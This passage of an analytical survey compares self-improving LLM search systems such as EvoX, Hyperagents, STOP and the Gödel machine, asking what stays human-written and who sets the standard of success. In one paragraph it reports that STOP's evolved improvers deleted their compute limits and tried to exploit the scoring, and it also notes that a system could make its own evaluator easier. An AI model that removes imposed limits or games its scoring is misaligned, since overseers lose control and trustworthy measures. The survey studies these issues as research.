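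Deletion also limits the search, because PromptQuine can only return words from the starting prompt, in their original order, and so whoever supplies that prompt sets the whole search space. PromptQuine could never add advice about converting units, for example.

An instruction can also direct a model towards gibberish. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) includes a request for new prompts in which 65% to 80% of the tokens are invented strings such as "zq!7aa". It lists readable words to avoid, including "globe", "key" and "ritual". Promptbreeder sometimes produced gibberish without an instruction to do so, partly because of its high sampling temperature. Instructed rewriting can therefore produce such prompts, but usually only if someone asks for them or adds randomness.

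### When a narrow operator searches well

Low variety can help a search when the best program has the same skeleton as the current one, because an operator that changes only directions and actions will avoid many useless edits. An operator that creates a new skeleton each time might never adjust any of them properly.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* tested 15 models on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities, improving prompts and packing bins. For each task, all models started with the same candidates and used the same selection rule. The researchers measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. Average novelty did not predict the final score.

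How often a model's new candidates beat their parents was a better predictor of final scores. A regression based on each model's unaided ability and the average size of its changes explained 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the rate of improvement over parents raised this to 37%, and the size of the changes then had almost no effect. Large changes seem to have hurt mainly because they improved on the parent less often. Some of the link between improvement rate and final score is automatic, though, because a run with frequent improvements will tend to end with a higher score.

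On one 60-city routing task, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-7B-Instruct performed similarly without search. During the search, Gemini's candidates became more alike and kept improving, while Mistral's stayed varied but improved little. Across the tasks, novelty made an improvement more likely only when the candidates in a generation were already close together, which suggests that variety is most useful near good solutions.

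To test cause and effect, the researchers replaced part of a strong model's output with candidates from a model that improved on its parents less often, choosing pairs of models with similar unaided ability. The more they replaced, the worse the search did on the 60-city route and on bin packing. The effect on prompts for summarising was weaker and less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that changing models may alter more than the rate of improvement. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and all the runs were short, at 30 generations of ten candidates.

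Despite these results, the repetition in the chains that Gurkan and colleagues studied is still a problem. A narrow operator is efficient when it makes many different small changes and some of them help, but one that alternates between two programs produces nothing new after the second step, whatever the task. Selection might interrupt such cycles by choosing a different parent, but how it interacts with an operator's repetition is still an open question.

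Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing an instruction on a chain without selection before using it in a search. The test could identify wording that leads to constant repetition, but it would favour "exploratory modifications" even for a task that mainly needs fine adjustment. It makes sense to also record how often new candidates score higher than their parents, which requires running the evaluator.

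## Letting the model rewrite the search strategy, and what stays human-written

A designer who tests instructions beforehand still has to choose one policy for the whole run, even though bold changes may help early and small ones later. In EvoX, a 2026 system developed mainly at UC Berkeley, a model changes the policy during the run by rewriting part of the search program's code when progress stops. Other systems let a model rewrite the problem prompt, the optimiser's instructions, or the code an agent uses to modify itself.

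### What EvoX can rewrite

In *EvoX*, a search strategy is a Python class with two functions. One controls how scored programs enter the population. The other picks a parent, any other programs to show as inspiration, and one of three kinds of change: local refinement, structural variation or free-form variation.

Before the search starts, a lightweight model uses the problem description to write prompts for these kinds of change. EvoX evolves how the strategy chooses among these mutation prompts, but the strategy can't reword them.

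A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The search runs for a window of W evaluations under the current strategy. In a run of 100 evaluations, W is 10.
2. The program measures the gain Δ in the best score over that window. If Δ is below a threshold, it requests a new strategy.
3. GPT-5 receives a successful earlier strategy to modify, some others as inspiration, and a summary of the population, such as the spread of scores and how often the search has used each parent.
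4. If the new code passes a validity check, it takes over with the existing population. If repeated attempts fail, the old strategy stays.

Each strategy gets a score for its window:

J = Δ · log(1 + s) / √W

where s is the best score at the start of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains made from a high score, which are usually harder to get. A gain of 0.05 counts about four times as much from 0.5 as from 0.1.

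When s is zero, J is zero however large the gain. One of the paper's runs, on the Heilbronn triangle problem (placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible), started from a score of zero. It made most of its progress in the first 26 evaluations, but J for its first window was zero. GPT-5 can't correct this by rewriting the strategy, because J isn't part of the code it may change.

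The request that has GPT-5 rewrite the search strategy is also fixed, like Promptbreeder's hyper-mutation prompt. It explains the interface, describes when to use each kind of change, says that high scores and diversity are both valuable, and tells the model to design a strategy "wisely and adaptively".

### EvoX against a strategy that never changes

Every run begins with a strategy that picks parents and inspiration at random and always requests free-form variation. The researchers also ran this strategy without letting the model rewrite it, using the same model to write programs and the same 100 evaluations. The table gives averages over three runs for six of the 14 tasks.

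| Task | Better | GPT-5, fixed | GPT-5, EvoX | Gemini 3 Pro, fixed | Gemini 3 Pro, EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.4905 | 2.6324 | 2.5564 | 2.6328 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0261 | 0.0316 | 0.0318 | 0.0359 |
| Signal filtering | Higher | 0.5484 | 0.6580 | 0.5527 | 0.7351 |
| Transaction scheduling | Higher | 4,124 | 4,292 | 4,037 | 4,268 |
| Cloudcast | Lower | 659.0 | 662.3 | 629.8 | 623.7 |
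| LLM-SQL | Higher | 0.7201 | 0.7231 | 0.7380 | 0.7278 |

Over all 14 tasks and both models, EvoX had the better average in 26 of 28 comparisons. This is strong evidence that changing the strategy helps, though three runs are too few to determine the size of the gain. Some margins are tiny, and the result for signal filtering with GPT-5 is 0.7106 in one of the paper's tables and 0.6580 in another. In the Gemini runs, GPT-5 wrote the strategies, so EvoX also had some help from a second model.

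The comparisons with OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve are weaker evidence for rewriting, because the fixed random strategy's average already matched or beat all three in 7 of 12 comparisons on systems problems. On the mathematical tasks it did so in only 2 of 16.

Rewriting the strategy mattered at different points in different runs. In one signal-filtering run, the random strategy gained 0.03 and a first rewrite, which concentrated on the best programs, gained 0.01. GPT-5 then wrote a strategy that combined programs good at different things, such as smoothness and short delay, and the score rose by 0.12. That strategy was possible because the human-written evaluator reported those qualities separately. In a circle-packing run, about 93% of the gain came before the first rewrite. The remaining 7% still mattered because records on this problem differ in the third decimal place.

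Most of the strategies GPT-5 wrote are familiar, such as refining the best programs, sampling from several score bands, and favouring programs the search has rarely used. A programmer could write ten such strategies in advance and have the search switch to another whenever it stalls. Without a comparison against that setup, we can't separate the benefit of having a model write the strategies from the benefit of switching between them.

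### CodeEvolve's prompts and the missing ablation

*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of prompts alongside a population of programs. In the meta-prompting step, the search draws one program and one prompt at random. A model reads both and writes a richer prompt, and a second call uses the new prompt to change the program. The probability of taking this step starts at 20% and rises gradually, up to 50%, while the search isn't improving.

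A prompt's fitness is the score of the best program written under it. This rule favours prompts that are used often, since each use is another chance of a high score. It also credits a prompt for the quality of the program being edited, so a prompt that leads to a trivial edit of a near-record program can outrank one that greatly improves a poor program.

The model that rewrites prompts needs an instruction too. CodeEvolve supplies a generic template, which users may adapt to their task. The paper doesn't print the template, so it doesn't show how much of an evolved prompt the template called for. The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't show this for its meta-prompt evolution either.

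No ablation removes only the meta-prompting step. One ablation removes all the new components together, and others vary how many ancestors or inspiration programs the model sees. The full system had the best single result on every problem, but this doesn't show what the evolved prompts contributed.

Counts from the runs give some indirect evidence. On three problems, the meta-prompting step improved 42% to 59% of the programs in the weakest quarter, but at most 3% of those in the strongest quarter. The ordinary refinement step improved 12% to 13% of the strongest programs on the two problems with a reported figure. But refinement also shows the model a program's ancestors and picks better inspiration programs, so the difference may not come from the prompts.

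Assumpção and colleagues print the starting prompt and the best evolved prompt for packing 26 circles. Nearly all the human-written text survives, including the opening role description, the formulas, the time limit and the list of software libraries. The model mostly added text, such as a long list of possible methods and some more libraries. One addition puts computational efficiency above theoretical optimality, but an original line further down still favors accuracy over speed.

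The winning program starts from a hexagonal layout and improves it with a standard numerical optimiser. The evolved prompt recommends hexagonal patterns, but according to comments in the program, its layout and several other parts came from "inspiration 2", one of the other programs shown to the model. That program was therefore the more direct source of those parts, though an evolved prompt may have helped to produce it.

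### Optimising the optimiser's own prompt

Xu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *metaTextGrad*, more directly measured the effect of rewriting an optimiser's instruction. They started from two existing optimisers, TGD and ADAS-TG. TGD rewrites the prompts in a program that calls a language model, and ADAS-TG searches for a better arrangement of such calls. Each has a short, general description of its job. The model o1 reads that description, the optimiser's source code and one solved example, then proposes a description better suited to the task. The system runs the optimiser with the new description and keeps the description if the resulting program scores higher on validation questions.

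On Dyck Languages, where the task is to supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence, the rewritten description raised TGD's test accuracy from 10% to 24% and ADAS-TG's from 16% to 37%. A second component, which merges code from several optimisers, reached only 16% when used alone.

Better wording accounts for only part of these gains. Testing each new description requires another full optimisation run, so the improved optimisers had more chances to find a good program. TGD normally uses GPT-4o, so its new description also added advice from a stronger model. ADAS-TG seems to have used o1 already, so its gain is easier to attribute to the description.

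The last step of the program printed for Dyck Languages is to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the sequence is valid, but the task is to complete the sequence. Either the model ignored that instruction or the printed program isn't the one that scored 37%.

The full system beat the best baseline by about seven points on average over four benchmarks, but most of that lead came from Dyck Languages. Without that benchmark, the lead is about two points. Most of the advantage on Dyck Languages also disappeared on Claude 3 Haiku, a model not used to develop the new description, where the full system scored 35% and the original ADAS-TG scored 34%.

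Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the top level by hand. That level prompts o1 to identify what the optimiser "should pay attention to" for the given task, and no part of the system can revise that request.

### Agents that edit their own editing procedure

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with benchmark results. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system archives the new agent if it runs and can still edit a codebase. But a hand-written procedure that the agent can't alter determines from the results what each edit should address.

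*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. Its agent is one Python program containing a task agent, which answers the questions, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The paper compares this agent with a version in which the original meta agent makes every edit. The scores below are medians of five runs on held-out tasks.

| Task | Start | Fixed meta agent | Editable meta agent |
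|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |

The first row overstates the benefit. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the fixed meta agent usually failed to correct that. If about half the papers were accepted, an agent that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5, so much of the 0.710 may come from learning the format. The robot task is a better guide to the size of the effect, although there too the starting agent often wrote code that didn't run.

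People could get similar results by adapting the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to each task. The adapted version scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots, and the differences from the editable version weren't statistically significant. On coding, where the original procedure already fitted the task, the editable version reached 0.267 on the full benchmark and the original reached 0.307, but the two started from different scores. Letting the model edit the procedure seems to have replaced some human tailoring without clearly improving on it.

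A transfer test best isolates the meta agent's contribution. The researchers took agents evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the meta agent fixed for 50 iterations. The score rose by 0.630 when they transferred both the meta agent and the task agent, 0.620 with only the meta agent, 0.100 with only the task agent, and zero with neither. So the evolved meta agent had become better at producing task agents, even on a new task. It had acquired a log of past scores and a memory of earlier attempts. The starting agent again failed on output format, so these gains also include fixing that.

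*Hyperagents* keeps the choice of parents and the evaluation fixed in its main experiments, and both affect the outcome. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). People, not the agent, redesigned that score.

| System | What can change | What governs the change | What stays fixed |
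|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Programs and the strategy code | A prompt for rewriting the strategy | That prompt, the three kinds of change, the trigger, J and the evaluator |
| CodeEvolve | Programs and the problem prompt | A template for enriching prompts | That template, the fitness rules and the evaluator |
| metaTextGrad | The task program, the optimiser's description and its code | One prompt for descriptions and one for combining code | Both prompts, the validation questions and the accuracy measure |
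| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | A hand-written procedure that sets the goal of each edit | That procedure, the language models and the benchmark |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The current meta agent, descended from a human-written one | Choice of parents, language models and evaluation |

### The regress, and whether self-editing ends it

In four of these five systems, a fixed instruction or procedure governs the highest level of change. Making it editable requires another instruction for editing it. In Promptbreeder's notation, where H rewrites the mutation-prompts, some G would have to rewrite H:

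H′ = LLM(G + H), and so on.

Adding levels only moves the fixed text upwards. Zhang and colleagues give this argument as their reason for letting the meta agent edit itself.

In principle, there could always be another prompt for rewriting the one below it, but the evaluation budget runs out long before then, because each higher level has less evidence for choosing a better instruction. EvoX needs ten program evaluations to score one strategy. Testing ten versions of its rewriting prompt, with ten strategies for each, would take 1,000 evaluations, ten times its whole budget. Each version would still have only ten noisy strategy scores behind it.

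Self-editing removes the need for another level. Instead of writing H, a designer can have the model apply an instruction to itself:

M₁ = LLM(M₀ + M₀), M₂ = LLM(M₁ + M₁), and so on.

Every instruction in this sequence can be revised, so the reply refutes the claim that some instruction must always stay fixed. But the process still has a human starting point, because a person wrote M₀, and M₀ determines what the first revision is likely to be. Similarly, a compiler written in its own language can compile every later version of itself, but something else had to compile the first version.

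The sequence also needs a way to separate good revisions from bad ones. If M₁ is "Thank you for the instruction", M₂ may be useless, and nothing in the formula restores M₀. To handle this risk, the Darwin Gödel Machine admits only agents that can still edit code, and EvoX uses a validity check. People wrote both tests and the benchmarks that rank whatever passes them.

A system could also edit its evaluator, but it would then need some standard for accepting the new one. If the old evaluator supplies that standard, the first change still depends on the human-written evaluator. If the system accepts any change, it can raise its score by making the test easier. Even the Gödel machine, which can revise its own proof-searching code, proves that a change is an improvement relative to a utility function its designers specify.

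*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reaches a related result by treating all the editable code as data. Given the same model calls and evaluation feedback, one fixed program could simulate the whole run, including every edit to the improver. Self-editing therefore doesn't expand which problems the system can solve in principle, but the transfer test suggests it can make good solutions much quicker to find.

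### Does the starting text lose its influence?

A human starting point matters less if its effect disappears after enough revisions. Suppose each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping any given sentence. About 35% of the original sentences would remain after ten rewrites, and about 0.5% after 50. Only rewrites in the same line of descent count, and an EvoX run of 100 evaluations allows at most about ten. Selection can also preserve a sentence, and a model asked to enrich a prompt is unlikely to delete much, as CodeEvolve's best prompt illustrates.

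Even when the words of a human-written prompt disappear, their effect can remain in the programs they helped to produce, so scores are a better test of the prompt's influence than wording. *Hyperagents* reports scores for mathematics grading after 200 iterations with an editable meta agent. Runs from the simple starting agent reached a median of 0.610, and runs from the transferred agents reached 0.640. The difference wasn't significant, which is consistent with the transferred agents' head start fading. However, both groups descend from the same human-written agent, so comparing them can't show whether that agent's influence had faded.

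A third starting point suggests that human work can remain valuable. The researchers started the search with ProofAutoGrader, a published hand-designed grader, as the task agent. ProofAutoGrader scores 0.670 without any search, more than the median from either of the other starting points. The best agent found after 200 iterations scored 0.700, though a best score isn't directly comparable with medians of five runs.

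EvoX also tried four different starting strategies on the Heilbronn problem. From each one, the version that could rewrite its strategy did better than the fixed version. This shows that rewriting can improve on several starting points, but not that the starting point stops mattering. Evidence for that would be differences between the four groups shrinking relative to the ordinary variation between runs.

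A suitable experiment would give the same system five starting texts by different people, including one with bad advice, and keep the model, first programs, evaluator and budget the same. At regular intervals, the researchers would calculate

influence = V_start / (V_start + V_run)

where V_start is the variance in score due to the starting text and V_run is the variance between runs from the same text. If influence falls towards zero, the starting text is losing its effect on the score. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two texts takes about 16 runs of each, for the usual 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. The experiments in this section used three to five.

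The result would be easier to interpret with a second set of runs that keeps the starting texts fixed throughout. If the starting texts lose influence equally fast in both sets, rewriting isn't the cause. The task must also leave room for improvement, or scores could converge just because every run approaches the best possible value. The researchers could also swap the current instructions between two runs halfway through, leaving the populations in place. If later scores depend on which instructions a run received, the text still has an effect of its own. If they depend on which population it kept, the starting text now acts mainly through the programs it helped to create.

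## Whether such search counts as an agent improving itself

FunSearch's prompts contain only about 25 words of English, but that doesn't make it self-improving. The functions it finds get better, while FunSearch is the same program after a run as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a coding agent that people wrote, yet it does edit its own code. So the amount of human-written text doesn't settle whether a system improves itself. The term "self-improvement" combines four questions that can have different answers:

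1. What changes: an answer, a prompt, the search procedure, or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts)?
2. Who supplied the content of the change?
3. Does the change make later improvement better?
4. Who sets the standard of success?

In the arithmetic example from the first section, the best task-prompt went from 61 correct answers to 74. Later variants start from a better parent, so they tend to score higher too. But the mutation-prompt hasn't changed, and the search is no better at improving prompts than it was at the start. To show that a new procedure is better at improving prompts than the old one, an experimenter would have to give both the same starting prompt and budget, then compare how much each raises the score.

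Whether a better task-prompt changes the agent depends on what we count as part of the agent. A better prompt leaves the language model itself unchanged, but it improves an agent defined as the model together with its prompts and the code that calls it.

### Prompts as the model's program

Fernando and colleagues defend the wider boundary with an analogy. Schmidhuber wrote in 1990 that a neural network's program is its weight matrix, so a network that rewrites its own weights is reprogramming itself. Rewriting the weights of a large language model takes a lot of computation, but the model's behaviour also depends heavily on its prompt, so the prompt can count as a program too. On this view, a model that rewrites its prompts changes its own program, and if it also rewrites its mutation-prompts, it changes how it makes those changes.

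The Promptbreeder paper calls a system self-referential if some part of it influences itself through a process that depends on its own state. Promptbreeder has several routes for this influence. Hyper-mutation produces new mutation-prompts from old ones. Task-prompts shape the model's worked answers, and the Lamarckian operator turns worked answers back into task-prompts.

The paper gives an example of this last route, from a set of algebra questions, in which an old prompt influenced its successor through the answers it produced. The old task-prompt began "Solve like a pro!" and advised the model to read carefully, understand the terms, choose wisely and double-check. The worked answers repeated that advice. The model read two of these answers, inferred the instruction behind them, and wrote a new task-prompt with the same four pieces of advice and an added request to solve the question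 step by step.

This argument shows that Promptbreeder is self-referential, but self-reference can also make a system worse. Fernando and colleagues observed that when the model's output simply becomes its next input, the process either drifts into irrelevance or gets stuck. Promptbreeder's loop leads to improvement because of the scoring, which comes from outside the loop.

The Promptbreeder paper describes its method as a way of extracting knowledge that the model already has. That fits the winning prompt "SOLUTION", which can't have taught the model any arithmetic. If the gain comes from better access to existing abilities, the model's training limits how large the gain can be.

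### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve supports a different argument for self-improvement, because one of its results affected the training of language models like those it runs on. Novikov and colleagues report that it "accelerated the training of the LLM underpinning AlphaEvolve itself". According to Google DeepMind (2025), it found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important kernel (a small routine the hardware runs very often) 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

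These two figures give a rough idea of how much more there was to gain from this kernel. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only that much.

The 1% cut in training time can't benefit the model that found it, because that model had already finished training. It shortens training for later models, but that alone doesn't make them better at writing programs. Google would have to use the saved time for something that does, such as more training. If each new generation of models found another 1% cut, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

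AlphaEvolve's effect on engineers' time may matter more, because faster engineering can speed up many parts of AI research, including parts that AlphaEvolve doesn't work on. Google DeepMind reports that the time needed to optimise a kernel fell from weeks of expert effort to days.

So AlphaEvolve helped produce its successors, though the measured effect was small and people decided whether to adopt the change. This result depended on what its users chose to optimise. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* uses the same kind of loop to improve encryption code, which has no obvious connection to AlphaEvolve's own abilities.

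### What the search cannot change

Fernando and colleagues, who designed Promptbreeder, acknowledge that it invents new ways of generating variants but not of evaluating them, and that it relies throughout on a fitness function people specify. The arrangement of prompts is also fixed. The search can rewrite the two task-prompts, but it can't add a third, apply one only to certain questions, or change the order of the steps. Fernando and colleagues contrast this with human thought, which may be able to reorganise its own procedure.

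Because its evaluator is fixed, Promptbreeder cannot detect that checking only the final letter lets bad reasoning through. In the algebra example, one of the two worked answers contains faulty algebra, but the program had stored it as correct, presumably because the final letter matched the answer key.

Gideoni and colleagues make a similar criticism of searches over programs. They argue that people usually design the search space, the domain knowledge and the evaluation, and that these parts often matter most. Some researchers call these searches open-ended because a program can in principle compute anything computable, but Gideoni and colleagues call the result "a confined form of open-endedness".

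### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The term "self-improvement" better fits a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built one of the first such systems with a language model in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They regard Promptbreeder and OPRO as methods for producing better prompts, not better scaffolds, which are programs that organise calls to a language model.

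STOP starts with a short scaffold called the seed improver. It takes a program and a utility function (a scoring rule), asks the model for better versions of the program, and returns the one that scores highest. The improver is itself a program, so STOP can give the improver its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û is the average score, over a set of practice tasks, of the programs an improver produces. A new improver therefore gets a high score if it is good at improving other programs.

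The main practice task was to work out which bits of a ten-bit string determine its label when some labels are wrong. The average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Zelikman and colleagues then used one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five other tasks without further changes.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver |
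|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between grids of strings | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a graph in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Bit strings with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Both improvers began with the same programs, so this comparison addresses the question about later improvement. The evolved improver did better on all five tasks, though by only 1.5 points on the facility assignment task. The prompts used during self-improvement didn't show the model the practice task, which makes it less likely that the improver had specialised in it. But the table covers only one evolved improver, so it doesn't show how often a run produces one this good.

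An improver that is better at improving other programs isn't necessarily better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason progress within a run need not be steady. A direct test would have the seed improver and the evolved improver each rewrite the same third improver, then compare the results.

Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model doesn't change. This limit on the claim is reasonable, since the results with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral suggest that the model's ability determines whether rewriting the scaffold helps at all.

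Changing the weights isn't enough for recursive self-improvement either. In STaR, an earlier method that Zelikman and colleagues cite, a model learns from its own reasoning after a filter removes any that led to wrong answers. This changes the model's weights, but the model doesn't redesign the procedure that trains it. STOP changes its improvement procedure but leaves the model alone. People associate both kinds of change with self-improvement, and each method makes only one of them.

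People also had to put some rules where STOP couldn't rewrite them. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on computing into the seed improver's prompt. Later improvers deleted those limits and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the utility function, which STOP doesn't rewrite.

### Apparent improvement from noisy scores

We need evidence that a system improved before we ask whether it improved itself. Gideoni and colleagues tested automatically designed scaffolds on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. During the search, each score averaged only three evaluations. The selected scaffolds did much worse on the test set, where they all scored lower than a simple human-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer.

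The researchers then evaluated the selected scaffolds ten times each. Their scores on the original problems were also lower than during the search, so luck had influenced the selection. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were about equally good. Similarly, if a system edits its own scaffold and keeps whichever version scored highest in a noisy test, it will appear to improve steadily even when the new versions are no better.

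### The Gödel machine as a stricter standard

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, requires proof that a change is beneficial before the machine makes it. The machine's first software contains a program for acting in the world, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

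u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current software and go on searching)

When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the new program takes over and may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The proof shows that switching now is better than waiting, even allowing for every better program the machine might find later. It also accounts for how the switch affects all later rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that this removes the need for separate levels of instructions, each rewriting the one below.

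This standard is more demanding than STOP's in two ways. STOP tests a new improver on a few practice tasks, whereas a Gödel machine must prove that a change is worth making. A Gödel machine must also be able to modify all of its own software. A language model's weights count as software because they are stored numbers that a program could overwrite, so a system with a frozen model falls short of the standard even if it can edit all of its prompts and code.

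People still set the standard of success in such a search. They also set it for the Gödel machine, whose goal *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, describes as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine may replace this function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If an external standard means that a system isn't improving itself, then the Gödel machine isn't improving itself either.

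It does mean that "improvement" only has meaning relative to that standard. In Schmidhuber's example, an environment forever rewards one simple action, and the machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to perform that action faster. This would raise its utility but leave it unable to improve any further.

Requiring proof is a serious limitation, because the machine must ignore every useful change whose benefit it can't prove. A practical proof that "SOLUTION" is a better prompt than "Let's think step by step" is hard to imagine, yet a test on a few hundred questions gives good evidence. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm is a compromise. It lets a learner modify its own learning rule and periodically undoes modifications that weren't followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The algorithm judges a modification partly by the later modifications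 it leads to, whereas EvoX judges a strategy by the gain over a single window and so could reject one that would lead to larger gains later.

### Do human seeds disqualify the claim?

Promptbreeder's most successful mutation-prompt was nearly a copy of its designers' hyper-mutation prompt. Someone might conclude that such a system only repeats ideas people gave it, and so doesn't improve itself.

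The usual reply is that every learner starts from priors. A child learns with an inherited brain and a language that other people developed. Even a Gödel machine begins with software and axioms written by people, and with a bias towards some proof methods, for instance by giving shorter ones a higher probability. Schmidhuber also suggests using existing learning algorithms as its first policy. If starting from human-written seeds ruled out self-improvement, the Gödel machine would not qualify either, although Schmidhuber designed it to meet the strictest definition.

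The reply defeats the objection as a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular system improves itself. A program that tries 56 human-written mutation-prompts and keeps the best one also starts from priors and yields a useful result, namely which prompt works best. But it can never have a better mutation-prompt than the best one on the list. A stronger claim of self-improvement requires evidence that the system produced something useful that wasn't in its seeds.

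In STOP, the same seed improver led to gains with GPT-4 and losses with two other models, so the seed alone can't explain the gains. One evolved improver in Zelikman and colleagues' paper keeps the three best programs, stops after three rounds without progress, and adjusts how often it explores new ideas. The seed improver does none of this. However, the evolved improver's prompt still asks the model to be as creative as it can. This instruction probably comes from the seed, which the researchers designed to encourage creativity. They tried several versions of the seed's prompt and kept the one that led GPT-4 to the most novel proposals.

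The ideas GPT-4 contributed often came from humans too. It proposed beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, none of which came from the seed. These techniques are decades old, and GPT-4 had presumably learned them in training.

Novikov and colleagues report similar evidence for AlphaEvolve. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it improved on the best known construction in 20% and matched it in 75%. It always started from a simple or random construction, which can't have contained the new results. People still chose the problems and how to formulate them, and a formulation can contain a great deal of knowledge.

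Seeds therefore matter for two narrower questions, attribution (who deserves credit for a gain) and scope (how far the system could go without more human text). Suppose two systems each gain ten points on a new task, but one needs an expert to write a page of advice and the other needs only a scoring script. The gains are equally real, but the second system could produce them on many more tasks. STOP's evolved improver needed no new advice for its five extra tasks, though the researchers supplied a utility function and a starting program for each.

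Human help during the search challenges the claim of self-improvement more seriously than human-written seeds do. If people read the results, correct the evaluator and start again, as the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues did, the people and the program share credit for the improvement over several weeks. Fernando and colleagues write that Promptbreeder works without humans in the loop, unlike Picbreeder, an earlier system in which people choose among evolving images. This is true of a single run, but the designers adjusted the operators during preliminary experiments.

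### A two-by-two test for attribution

Researchers can measure how much of a gain depends on expert text and how much on evolution by testing each with and without the other. This takes four sets of runs with the same model, evaluator and budget. Half of them use minimal text, which only states the task, and the other half add expert advice. Within each half, some runs use evolution and the others use plain sampling, which sends the same request repeatedly and keeps the best result. Here is an invented example:

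| | Plain sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 50 | 54 |
| Expert text | 60 | 68 |

The total gain is 18 points, but the credit for each part depends on which one we add first. If we add the expert text first, it gains 10 points and evolution then gains 8. If we add evolution first, it gains 4 points and the text then gains 14. Averaging over the two orders gives

text: (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 points

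search: (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't show that 4 of the 18 points appear only when expert text and evolution are combined, because 2 of those points are credited to each. A paper should therefore report all four scores as well as the two averages.

The test guards against a common mistake. Comparing evolutionary search that uses expert text with plain sampling that uses minimal text can lead researchers to attribute all 18 points to the search, when the search alone gains 4. Gideoni and colleagues found that many published comparisons give different systems different prompts. The combined effect can also be negative. For example, expert advice might bring plain sampling so close to the best possible score that evolution can add less.

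Random variation between runs affects the combined effect more than the averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs and each of the four cells has five runs, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each average and 3.6 points for the combined effect. The 6 points for search would then be fairly clear, but the combined effect of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing its standard error to 2 points would take 16 runs per cell.

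The averages divide only the gain over the first cell, whose score of 50 already depends on the model, the evaluator, the choice of search space and the minimal text. Plain sampling also uses the evaluator to pick its best result, so the 6 points measure the value of feeding results back into the search, not the value of selection itself. A third row, with advice of similar length written by a model, would help separate the effect of an expert's knowledge from that of a longer prompt.

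This test concerns the source of a system's gains and doesn't show whether the system has become better at improving itself. All the gains could come from evolution even if the system used the same procedure throughout.

### The four questions applied to each system

| System | What changes | Main sources of the content | Does later improvement get better? | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
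| EvoPrompt and OPRO | Task-prompts | Human seeds or example problems; the model | No, the procedure is fixed | People, through labelled questions |
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts and mutation-prompts | Human seed lists; the model | Perhaps slightly; the evidence is weak | People, through labelled questions |
| FunSearch | A function inside a fixed program | The model, within a human-written skeleton | No, the procedure is fixed | People, through the evaluator |
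| AlphaEvolve | Programs and some of its own instructions | The model; often expert advice | Evolved instructions helped in one ablation; faster training may help later models | The user, through the evaluator |
| STOP | The improver's code | The model, starting from a human-written improver | Yes with GPT-4, including on new tasks | People, through utility functions |
| EvoX | Programs and the search strategy | The models; human-written types of change | Probably within a run | People, through the evaluator and the strategy score |
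| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that edits it | The model, starting from a human-written agent | Yes, in a test on a new task | People, through benchmarks |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any of its software | Its proof search, starting from human-written axioms | Yes, by proof | People, at first, through the utility function |

None of the practical systems in the table changes its model's weights during a run, and all rely on a standard that people set. They differ most in whether they get better at making improvements as they go, so that is the most useful question for deciding what to call them.

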